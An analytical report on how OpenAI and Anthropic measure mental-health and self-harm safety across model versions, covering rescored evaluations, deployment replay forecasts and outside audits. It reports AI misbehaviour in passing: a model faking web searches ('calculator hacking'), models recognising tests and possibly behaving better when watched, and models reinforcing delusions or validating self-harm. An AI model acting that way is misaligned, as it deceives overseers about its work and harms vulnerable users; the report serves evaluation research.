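| Area | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's failures compared with April | Sol's failures compared with July |
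|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.981 | 0.820 | 0.991 | 53% lower | 95% lower |
| Emotional reliance | 0.981 | 0.915 | 0.953 | 147% higher | 45% lower |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 129% higher | 9% higher |

On mental health, Sol scores one percentage point above GPT-5.5's April score and 17 points above its July score. On emotional reliance, whether Sol does better or worse than GPT-5.5 depends on which of the two scores is used. On self-harm, Sol fails more than twice as often as GPT-5.5 did in April, but only slightly more often than it did in July. The self-harm difference from April would be statistically significant with a few hundred independent results per model, while the difference from July would need more than 6,000.

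The standard self-harm test, which uses fixed conversations, has the same problem. GPT-5.5 scored 0.959 in April and 0.917 in July, and Sol scored 0.945. Sol's failure rate is therefore about a third higher than GPT-5.5's April rate and about a third lower than its July rate.

Comparing Sol with Terra and Luna avoids the problem of two sets of scores, because all three were new in July and had no earlier scores to reuse. Sol did worst of the three on self-harm, failing in 14.4% of replies, compared with 5.3% for Terra and 9.5% for Luna. It also did worst on emotional reliance, though Luna did only slightly better.

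### Scores that did not change

The July table also includes GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. Their nine scores on the simulated tests match the April scores to three decimal places. A model's replies vary from run to run, so retesting would almost certainly have changed some of these scores. OpenAI probably copied the older scores from the April card and retested only GPT-5.5.

The results on hateful content support this. By July, OpenAI had merged its separate tests for hate and harassment into one. The three older models had scored much lower on harassment than on hate in April, so a combined test should have changed their results. But their scores in the July table are exactly their old hate scores. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.868 to 1.000. OpenAI had traced the low April score to a grader that penalised acceptable translations.

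The columns in this table may not be comparable. If the self-harm test became stricter between April and July, the older models' scores come from an easier test than Sol's. If only GPT-5.5 changed, the comparison is valid and the result is alarming, because Sol's self-harm failure rate is about six times that of GPT-5.4 Thinking (14.4% against 2.3%).

### Possible causes

OpenAI gives two general reasons why scores differ between cards. Its comparison values come from "recent snapshots" of earlier models, which are copies saved on particular dates, and policies, graders and datasets change over time. OpenAI does not say which reason applies to GPT-5.5, and a ninefold rise in failures is larger than the slight differences it describes as usual.

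The August card offers some indirect evidence. OpenAI retested two Instant models whose scores it had published in May.

| Simulated test | GPT-5.3 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant, August | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.924 | 0.816 | 0.913 | 0.839 |

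Failures on self-harm roughly doubled for both Instant models, as they had for GPT-5.5 between April and July. A model update probably doesn't explain the change for GPT-5.5 Instant, because OpenAI listed its May and June updates in separate columns. A stricter self-harm test would explain the higher failure rates of all three models. GPT-5.3 Instant also went from scoring slightly higher than GPT-5.5 Instant in May to scoring slightly lower in the August retest.

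A stricter test is a poor explanation for GPT-5.5's drop in mental health scores, because only GPT-5.5 fell sharply. Both Instant models still scored above 0.98 in August, and Sol, Terra and Luna all scored at least 0.985 in July. A different snapshot or reasoning setting could have caused the drop. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting but did not give a setting for the April and July simulated tests. The cause is unclear, and there may be more than one.

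OpenAI has not explained the rescoring since. It added a passage to the July card on August 3, but that passage was about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The August card and the September card for GPT-6 Astra both include mental health results but no explanation of the rescoring.

### The earlier rescoring of GPT-5

OpenAI had rescored a model before. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in OpenAI's October card and 0.688 in its November card. Both cards probably tested the same snapshot, because both identify it by the date August 15. OpenAI had warned in October that its tests of emotional reliance and mental health were new and "may evolve over time".

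This time OpenAI also rescored the October version, so each card contains a complete comparison.

| Test | August to October version, October card | August to October version, November card | Fall in failures, October card | Fall in failures, November card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 to 0.976 | 0.688 to 0.986 | 95% | 96% |
| Mental health | 0.273 to 0.926 | 0.251 to 0.944 | 90% | 93% |
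| Self-harm intent | 0.874 to 0.933 | 0.893 to 0.893 | 47% | None |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 to 0.890 | 0.858 to 0.943 | 44% | 60% |

On emotional reliance, the gain shrank from 47 percentage points to 30, but the relative fall in failures barely changed. The large improvements on emotional reliance and mental health therefore do not depend on which version of the test OpenAI used, but the improvement on self-harm intent does. In November, OpenAI gave both model versions the same score on self-harm intent, so an apparent halving of failures disappeared within about two weeks.

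### What a comparison over time needs

The developer has to keep frozen snapshots of its old models, along with the system prompt and reasoning setting used with each, because these also affect the replies. For simulated conversations, it also needs to save the model that plays the user. Each column of a results table should name the exact version tested, as OpenAI's August card does for GPT-5.5 Instant, because a column headed only "GPT-5.5" could refer to different models in April and July.

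The developer should also archive the model's replies. If the grader or the policy changes, the developer can regrade the old replies without running the old model again, so any change in the score must come from the grading. If the simulated users change, the developer has to run the frozen snapshot, because the old model never answered the new users.

By changing one thing at a time, the developer can find out how much each contributed. These figures are invented.

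| Model snapshot | Simulated users | Grader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | April | April | 0.98 |
| April | April | July | 0.94 |
| April | July | July | 0.90 |
| July | July | July | 0.82 |

Here the new grader lowers the score by four points, the new simulated users by another four, and the new snapshot by eight. The size of each drop can depend on the order of the changes, since a stricter grader may have a larger effect with harder simulated users. Readers could still use a table like this to see whether GPT-5.5 itself had become less safe.

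Whenever the test or the grading changes, the developer should rescore old and new versions together. OpenAI did this for its medical test, HealthBench, in April 2026. Long answers tend to score higher on HealthBench because they have more chances to satisfy the criteria, so OpenAI began adjusting scores for length. It also updated the test's code and recalculated the results for earlier models. With the adjustment, GPT-5.1 fell from the highest score of the five models OpenAI listed, 64.2, to the lowest, 50.9, because its answers were much longer than the others'. Comparing GPT-5.5's adjusted score of 56.5 with GPT-5.1's unadjusted score would suggest a decline of almost eight points, when the adjusted scores show a gain of almost six.

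Keeping a core set of prompts the same at every release allows the rest of a test to be updated while results stay comparable with earlier ones. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 prompts stay the same. After the other 700 are updated, a frozen model still scores 0.90 on the core set, but its score on the rest falls from 0.93 to 0.83. The new prompts are probably harder, because the model is frozen and a change in the grader would probably have affected the core score too. The core set has to be fairly large, since a score of 0.90 on even 300 prompts has a margin of error of more than three points.

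The last requirement is a set of prompts hidden from the people training the model. OpenAI writes that its simulated tests "have enabled continued improvements in safety performance", which suggests its developers use the results to guide training. A model can then improve on the test without improving as much elsewhere, as Kutasov and colleagues found with Claude. If a new version gains ten points on the known prompts and one on the hidden ones, most of the gain is probably specific to the test.

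OpenAI takes similar precautions in other areas. Half the prompts in GPT-6 Astra's fixed jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. After Astra's training had finished, OpenAI also built several of the tests that check whether the model respects restrictions. It does not report a hidden set for the simulated mental health tests.

Keeping a core of prompts stable can conflict with keeping prompts hidden, because prompts that stay the same for years are more likely to influence training. Hiding part of the core helps if the developer rarely tests on that part. A developer that repeatedly picks the candidate model with the best hidden score gradually selects models that suit those prompts too.

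### When tests need to change

Keeping every test unchanged would also be a mistake. A grader that penalises harmless translations should be corrected, even though the new scores will no longer be comparable with the old ones. Policies improve as clinicians find problems with them, and a model that follows the new policy could lose points on a test based on the old one.

Old tests may also be a poor guide to real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues (2026) write that mental health safety tests rely mostly on small simulated sets, and that it is unknown how these relate to the language of real users. They propose auditing real conversations as well, and did so with more than 20,000 from an AI built for mental health support. Some of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes such a product and so has a commercial interest, but the criticism applies to any fixed set of prompts. A test from 2025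 won't include new ways of describing distress that people adopt later.

Tests can also become too easy for newer models. In September 2026 OpenAI retired two prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. On one, GPT-5.5, Sol and Terra had all scored 1.000 in July, so their scores could no longer be used to rank them.

But a saturated test can still reveal a regression. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 0.998 on that same test, while GPT-5.5 scored only 0.963 in April. OpenAI would have missed this drop if it had retired the test one release earlier. A developer can therefore keep a saturated test as an inexpensive check and use a harder one to measure progress.

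A developer can replace a test most safely when it can run both the old and new tests on both the outgoing and incoming models. This takes four runs instead of two, but only for a single release. It would have shown whether self-harm failures doubled or hardly changed from GPT-5.5 to Sol.

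## Replayed conversations and the GPT-5.6 forecast of July 2026

Developers have to keep rebuilding a challenge set as models and users change. OpenAI's replay method, deployment simulation, takes a new sample of real conversations for each release and has the new model write the next reply. In July 2026, OpenAI used it to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would give roughly 40% fewer disallowed replies on mental health than GPT-5.5. The method has predicted many kinds of failure fairly well. But when OpenAI tested it on GPT-5.4, the forecasts for all three kinds of sensitive conversation were less accurate than assuming the new model would fail as often as the old one.

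### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out OpenAI's procedure in June 2026. It has five steps.

1. Researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and drop everything after it.
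2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. The researchers fix the list of failures and the grader's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders read a sample of live conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

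Suppose a user has told GPT-5.5 over six messages that colleagues are sending coded signals, and the user's seventh message is selected for the sample. GPT-5.6 Sol receives the whole exchange up to that point, including GPT-5.5's six replies, and answers the seventh message. If 20 of 100,000 sampled replies on all subjects reinforce a delusion, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 turns.

Unlike a challenge set, a random sample keeps the real proportions, so conversations about delusions are as rare in the test as in ordinary use. The final step can also show that the forecast was wrong, which isn't possible with a challenge set score because it isn't a checkable prediction about ordinary use.

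Replay can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 Thinking began repeatedly using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking, and found afterwards that their audit would have caught it before release. They know of no other new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so this is limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

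### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. To measure how easily a model can recognise replayed conversations, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, largely because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

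The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about how it was being graded or monitored. Such remarks appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in 76% of tests designed to tempt a model into cheating.

The advantage is probably smaller for emotional conversations. None of the six groups concerned mental health. OpenAI also already builds many of its conventional tests from real conversations, which avoids this problem, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026). A model may recognise simulated users more easily, but the paper did not examine them.

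Newer models may also notice a replay more often. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. To replay a coding task, another model has to imitate the software tools, which may leave clues that replaying an ordinary chat would not. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The difference was about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, so awareness stated in the reasoning doesn't explain Astra's better result.

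### The June 2026 results

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, including hateful content and lying about tools. The study did not cover the Instant models.

The researchers measured each forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and live rates by the smaller, so an exact forecast has an error of 1. The median error was 1.5, which means that for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Forecasts and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecast that merely repeated the previous model's rates could also have a high correlation.

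A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about whether each failure will become more or less common. The paper compares replay with OpenAI's challenge sets on 27 predictions, covering nine categories over three releases. Replay got the direction right in 20 and the challenge sets in 16. In the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 and the challenge sets in 7.

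This advantage comes from only five cases, three of which concern extremism. No model had failed the extremism challenge set, so the set predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. The result illustrates the limits of a saturated test well, but it is weaker evidence that replay is better in general. All five disagreements favour replay, and an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

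For self-harm, both methods correctly predicted the direction of change in two of the three releases. The comparison leaves out mental health and emotional reliance, for which the paper had no challenge set results.

### The forecasts for sensitive conversations

The paper gives forecast and live rates for all three areas in the GPT-5.4 release. The table shows them as failing replies per 100,000 turns. The last two columns give the forecast's error and the error from assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would not change.

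| Area | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

In every row, the forecast was wrong about the direction of change from GPT-5.2's live rate. The emotional reliance result is the most worrying, because the live rate rose to two and a half times its earlier level when the forecast was for a slight fall.

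Chance could explain the error in the mental health forecast. About 200,000 conversations came from GPT-5.2, and if the researchers replayed each one once, the forecast of 3.1 per 100,000 is based on about six failing replies. The emotional reliance forecast would be based on about 21, which gives a 95% range of roughly 6.5 to 16 per 100,000. The live rate of 32.1 is far outside that range, so chance is unlikely to explain that error.

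OpenAI's test with simulated users also failed to predict the rise. According to OpenAI's July card, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed in 1.5% of replies about emotional reliance on that test, down from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

Part of the rise may have come from changes in how people used ChatGPT between January 2026, when the live sample for GPT-5.2 ended, and March, when the one for GPT-5.4 began. To separate this effect from faults in the simulation, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. They found that if the simulation had matched the live system perfectly, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The emotional reliance forecast was off by a factor of 3.0, so at least some of the error came from the simulation.

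That is partly good news, because OpenAI can fix faults in its software. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since changed this. The same fault probably explains their largest error, a forecast for calculator hacking that was 21 times too low.

### Whether replay beat simpler forecasts

Before looking at GPT-5.4's live results, the researchers registered the tests they would use to judge their forecasts. Replay did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). It was closer in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. This makes sense because assuming no change works well for categories that change little, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

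The comparison with challenge sets is harder to judge. The researchers converted challenge set scores into predicted live rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. Replay's predictions were closer to the true rates in six of nine categories. On self-harm, however, the challenge set's prediction of 4.5 failures per 100,000 was closer to the true 3.7 than replay's 5.5.

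The timing also weakens this result. The researchers registered forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. They first inspected the live results the next day, so they made the new forecasts after the release but without knowing the outcome. They later found two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, and correcting them made replay look less successful. The p-value for replay against the challenge sets was 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The researchers say the last figure should not count as confirmation. They deserve credit for publishing all three, because the 0.006 alone would have looked far more convincing.

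### The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol

For the July forecast, OpenAI replayed conversations from GPT-5.5 with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 itself, then compared the two simulated rates. This is better than comparing Sol's simulated rate with GPT-5.5's live one, because a fault in the simulation would affect both simulated rates and partly cancel out.

OpenAI expected about the same amount of disallowed content from Sol on average, with significant changes in two categories. Disallowed mental health replies fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns, while disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk because the absolute rate remained low.

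The mental health forecast agrees in direction with OpenAI's tests on simulated users, in which Sol also failed much less often than GPT-5.5. There is less reason to trust the forecast for sexual content, because replay predicted the wrong direction for that category in all three releases in the June paper, although OpenAI has since changed the simulation.

The mental health rates are surprisingly high. A rate of 0.03%, or 30 per 100,000, is about six times GPT-5.4's live rate in the June paper and three times the share of messages with any possible signs of psychosis or mania in OpenAI's October 2025 estimate. GPT-5.5 may really have been worse than GPT-5.4, or OpenAI may have broadened the grader's criteria. The grader may also produce many false positives, and OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare failures.

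If many of the flags are false alarms, the real fall could be much larger than 40%. There could also be no real fall, if Sol's style just sets off fewer false alarms. Clinicians could settle this by reading the flagged replies, since there would be only a few dozen in every 100,000.

OpenAI also reports a median simulation error of a factor of 1.2. It calculated this figure by comparing GPT-5.5's simulated rates with its live rates, so the figure does not measure the accuracy of the forecast for Sol. Errors were larger in the rarer categories, mostly by amounts that chance could explain.

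### Testing many categories at once

OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, to decide which changes were significant. Given the total number of failures, the test calculates the probability that chance alone would split them between the two models at least as unevenly as observed.

OpenAI does not say how many conversations it replayed, so this example assumes 100,000 per model and a fall from 30 failures to 18. If both models were equally likely to fail, 48 failures would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 18 about 11% of the time. With 200,000 conversations per model, the same 40% fall would be from 60 to 36, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

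OpenAI called a change significant if the p-value was below 0.1, twice the usual threshold, and did not correct for testing several categories. Suppose that it tested ten categories in which nothing had changed. Each would have up to a 10% chance of a false alarm, so on average there would be up to one. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

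and the chance of two or more is up to about 26%. The two changes that OpenAI reported are therefore more than one would expect from chance alone, but not by enough to rule it out. The actual risk is somewhat lower, because Fisher's test is cautious when failures are rare.

A strict correction for ten categories would lower the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01. Neither example above would pass it, even though a 40% fall in harmful replies would matter a lot if it were real.

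OpenAI applied the same lenient threshold to increases in harm and to improvements. A lenient threshold makes sense when looking for harm, because missing a real increase is usually worse than investigating a false one. It makes less sense as support for an improvement, because a false positive makes the new model look better than it is. OpenAI could replay a new random sample and test only the two flagged categories, which would weed out most false positives without making real increases harder to find.

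### What replay leaves out

Replay tests only one new reply, as do OpenAI's tests on fixed conversations, so it can't show how a new model would influence a user over many turns. OpenAI says that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments, but it did not give separate results for emotional reliance, the failure most likely to build up gradually.

The sample also leaves out many users, because OpenAI replays conversations only from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. The June study excluded workplace accounts, conversations with file attachments and Temporary Chats, while the July forecast excluded conversations with images. People who are ashamed of their thoughts may be more likely to opt out or use a Temporary Chat. If so, replay would undercount sensitive conversations, and nobody outside OpenAI can estimate by how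 much.

Replay cannot measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, the limit OpenAI gives for its experiments. GPT-5.4's live failure rate on self-harm was about seven times that limit, so replay could give a rough estimate of it. But the self-harm category includes failures of every severity, and the most dangerous ones may be too rare to appear. OpenAI therefore still uses challenge sets and other targeted tests for rare but severe risks.

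Checking a forecast is also difficult, because failure rates vary while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. They caution that edits to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Changes in users or settings can therefore make a forecast look wrong, and a forecast can also look right by luck.

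The GPT-5.6 card contains no check of OpenAI's earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible, and it said it would prioritize such checks in future cards. But the model safety sections of its cards for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.1 Terra (in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026) list neither a new forecast of this kind nor a check of the July one. OpenAI could make checks possible by keeping a copy of each old simulation and running it again after release.

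### Public conversations for outside researchers

Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so OpenAI tested whether replaying public ones could predict how often models fail in live use. The public conversations came from WildChat, which collected one million of them between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in live use.

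Estimates from WildChat were worse than those from private data but still informative. In Williams and colleagues' analysis of three models, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would fail less often, compared with 50% for guessing.

These estimates are probably too imprecise to compare two versions on sensitive conversations. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate, so a true rate of 5 per 100,000 could be estimated as anything from about 0.5 to 55. Even without that error, the sample is too small. If an old version failed 5 times in 100,000 conversations and a new one failed 10 times, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

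About two-thirds of the conversations contain no more than two user messages, too few to show much about delusions or attachment that develop slowly. People who know their conversations will be published may also avoid the subjects most relevant here.

Outside researchers could grade replies about mental health and self-harm much as OpenAI does if they had its written policies. OpenAI's graders judge these and other categories of disallowed content without the model's private reasoning, which they need only to detect some kinds of deception.

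Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. An OpenAI model read replies to 10,000 prompts and flagged anything it considered misaligned. The resulting ranking agreed with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, on 53 of 55 pairs of models. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. At 5 mental health failures per 100,000, each model would average only half a failure in 10,000 prompts, so the ranking must depend almost entirely on more common faults.

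Sheahan and Carroll call for newer public collections with longer conversations, which developers would check against their private data. The collections would also have to be much larger to be useful for mental health. At the same failure rate, a researcher would need about two million conversations, twice as many as WildChat contains, to find 100 failing replies.

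## Comparisons by Anthropic and outside researchers

Like OpenAI, Anthropic publishes comparisons of its own models, the Claude versions, and outside researchers have used their own prompts and simulated users to compare versions from several developers. The outside results support the developers' claims of progress on delusions but are more mixed on suicide and self-harm.

### Anthropic's three kinds of test

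In a December 2025 post on user well-being, Anthropic compared its Claude 4.5 models with the older Claude Opus 4.1 on how they handle suicide and self-harm. The simplest test uses single artificial messages. Some show clear risk, some are harmless, like questions about prevention research, and others are ambiguous, like fiction or indirect expressions of distress.

To do well in tests of longer, multi-turn conversations, Claude must ask clarifying questions, offer resources without being overbearing, and avoid both refusing too much and revealing too much.

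Anthropic also had each new model continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through a feedback button. The new model takes over partway through, a method Anthropic calls prefilling. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies and sometimes handled the conversation badly, so the test measures recovery, as OpenAI's challenge set does. Changing direction is harder because the new model processes those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

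The table shows how often each model responded appropriately. Anthropic ran all three tests without a system prompt.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn scenarios | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continued real conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, failures on single messages halved, a drop of only 1.4 percentage points. The longer tests had far more room for improvement, and failures fell from 44% to 14% in the multi-turn scenarios and from 64% to 9% in the continued conversations. The 4.5 models refused fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless single messages, so these gains did not come from refusing everything.

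### Delusions and pushback

Anthropic uses an automated audit to compare how models respond to delusions. One Claude model plays out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test, another model grades the transcript, and people check a sample of the grades. The three 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Anthropic published only relative scores, so readers can't tell how often any model encouraged a delusion.

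The same models did much worse when they continued older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5%, and Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, in 37%. Anthropic had not picked these conversations because they contained bad replies, so some may have needed little correction, but it still saw significant room for improvement in all three models.

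Anthropic thinks the ranking reflects a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, and then reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. This explanation fits the results of the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, though Anthropic did not test it by training two versions of one model. A developer that ran only the audit would have missed how rarely Opus 4.5 corrected a conversation that had already gone wrong.

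### Suicide and self-harm scores in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, gives error margins for the newer models. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and only Fable is available on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot.

| Model | Single messages, API | Multi-turn, API | Multi-turn, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
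| Mythos 5 | 99.67% ± 0.22 | 54% ± 14 | Not available |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% ± 0.30 | 58% ± 14 | 100% |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% ± 0.30 | 63% ± 10 | 90% ± 6 |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% ± 0.20 | 69% ± 9 | 90% ± 9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% ± 0.34 | 60% ± 14 | 94% ± 7 |

In the multi-turn test, Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user with a personality, aims and tactics specified by Anthropic's policy experts. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. This is stricter than OpenAI's simulated tests, which measure the share of replies that pass. Fable 5.1's 60% therefore does not show that it is less safe than an OpenAI model that scores 0.95.

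Anthropic compares Fable 5.1's 60% with Mythos 5's 54%. The margin of error on that six-point gain is about 20 points (√(14² + 14²)), so the new model could be clearly better or clearly worse. The four-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are forms of the same model, gives a rough measure of the noise.

The margins also give an idea of the test's size. If they are 95% margins, as in the December post, Fable 5.1's result corresponds to about 47 independent conversations:

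1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 47) ≈ 0.14.

With 50 conversations per version, a change would have to be about 28 points or more for an unpaired test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have narrower margins of error, probably because Anthropic tested each model with and without extended reasoning and combined the results.

Anthropic warns that older models' results vary between cards because it routinely updates its evaluations, so the gap between these figures and the 86% for Opus 4.5 in December is not reliable evidence of a severe regression. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 94% for that model and 64% for Opus 4.6, and attributes the gain to updated graders.

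### Regressions that Anthropic reported

In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported "some regressions" in responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It said that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them.

The Fable 5.1 card also shows a decline on single messages about disordered eating. The share of harmless replies to risky messages fell from 97.88% (± 0.67) for Fable 5 to 95.69% (± 0.96) for Fable 5.1. The failure rate doubled, and the 2.2-point drop is larger than its margin of error of about 1.2 points. Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as comparable to Mythos 5 in this area, but listed disordered eating as a small contributor to a lower overall score. On Claude.ai, the two Fable models scored almost the same, at 99.64% and 99.43%.

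Policy experts also read the conversations and found changes that the scores do not show. Mythos 5.1 more often asked users directly about suicidal thoughts, and it no longer promised unconditionally that crisis lines were confidential. But in replies that otherwise discouraged self-harm, it tended to implicitly validate self-harm as a way of coping, and it sometimes reinforced users' fears about seeking help. Anthropic partially fixed the problem before launch by adding instructions to the Claude.ai system prompt.

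The system prompt affects scores much more than any recent version change. With it, Fable 5.1's multi-turn score rose from 60% to 94%. People who use Claude through another company's app get this protection only if that company adds similar instructions, which Anthropic encourages. On Claude.ai, the score fell from 100% for Fable 5 to 94% for Fable 5.1. If each result comes from 50 conversations, failures rose from zero to three, a difference that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.24).

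Reported changes have been smaller in later models. Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, except that its replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, describes its mental health results as comparable to Opus 5's. If both models' multi-turn scores have margins of error of about nine points, a difference of up to 13 points between them would not be statistically significant.

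Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) highlights improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Fable 5.1's mental health scores do not automatically apply to Fable 5.2.

### Outside tests of delusions

The broadest outside comparison is Transluce's August 2026 evaluation, which covers 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. It used the same simulated user profiles for every model. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours that automated graders looked for. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the effects of the rest are less clear.

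GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of Transluce's simulated conversations, compared with about 2 to 36% for the newest models. Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult cases, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, but chance or small grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The newest models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user. A test with only direct requests would miss these cases.

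*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT itself. GPT-5 was less sycophantic, escalated less and reinforced delusions less, but it still showed substantial levels of harmful behaviour. The researchers also found that conversations with nearly the same average score could develop very differently from turn to turn.

Transluce's figure for GPT-4o comes from the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the same audit, found that GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was on average nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat interface. Transluce may therefore have overestimated how often ChatGPT users received such replies, and how much their experience improved when newer models arrived. Transluce found no such general gap for newer models.

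Axios' *Study* (2026) reports both companies' responses to Transluce's findings. OpenAI said the report "shows encouraging progress" and that more work was under way. Anthropic said such reports help show where its safeguards hold up and where they can improve, and pointed to its training and crisis classifiers. Neither reply addressed particular failure rates.

### Published prompts on three versions of GPT-5

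An outside comparison found a clear decline between versions on suicide and self-harm. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) gave four published sets of test prompts to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 through the API. They also tested Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, which has an interest in how Ash compares but less reason to favour one OpenAI version over another.

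One set contains 30 questions about suicide that McBain and colleagues (2025) had clinicians rate for risk. Another contains 30 prompts that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, wrote for its 2025 test of ChatGPT's safety, with ten each on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance abuse. Stamatis and colleagues collected 100 replies to every prompt from each model and had GPT-4o grade the replies.

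| Prompts | What the figure counts | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 suicide questions | Direct answers | 54% | 68% | 60% | 11% |
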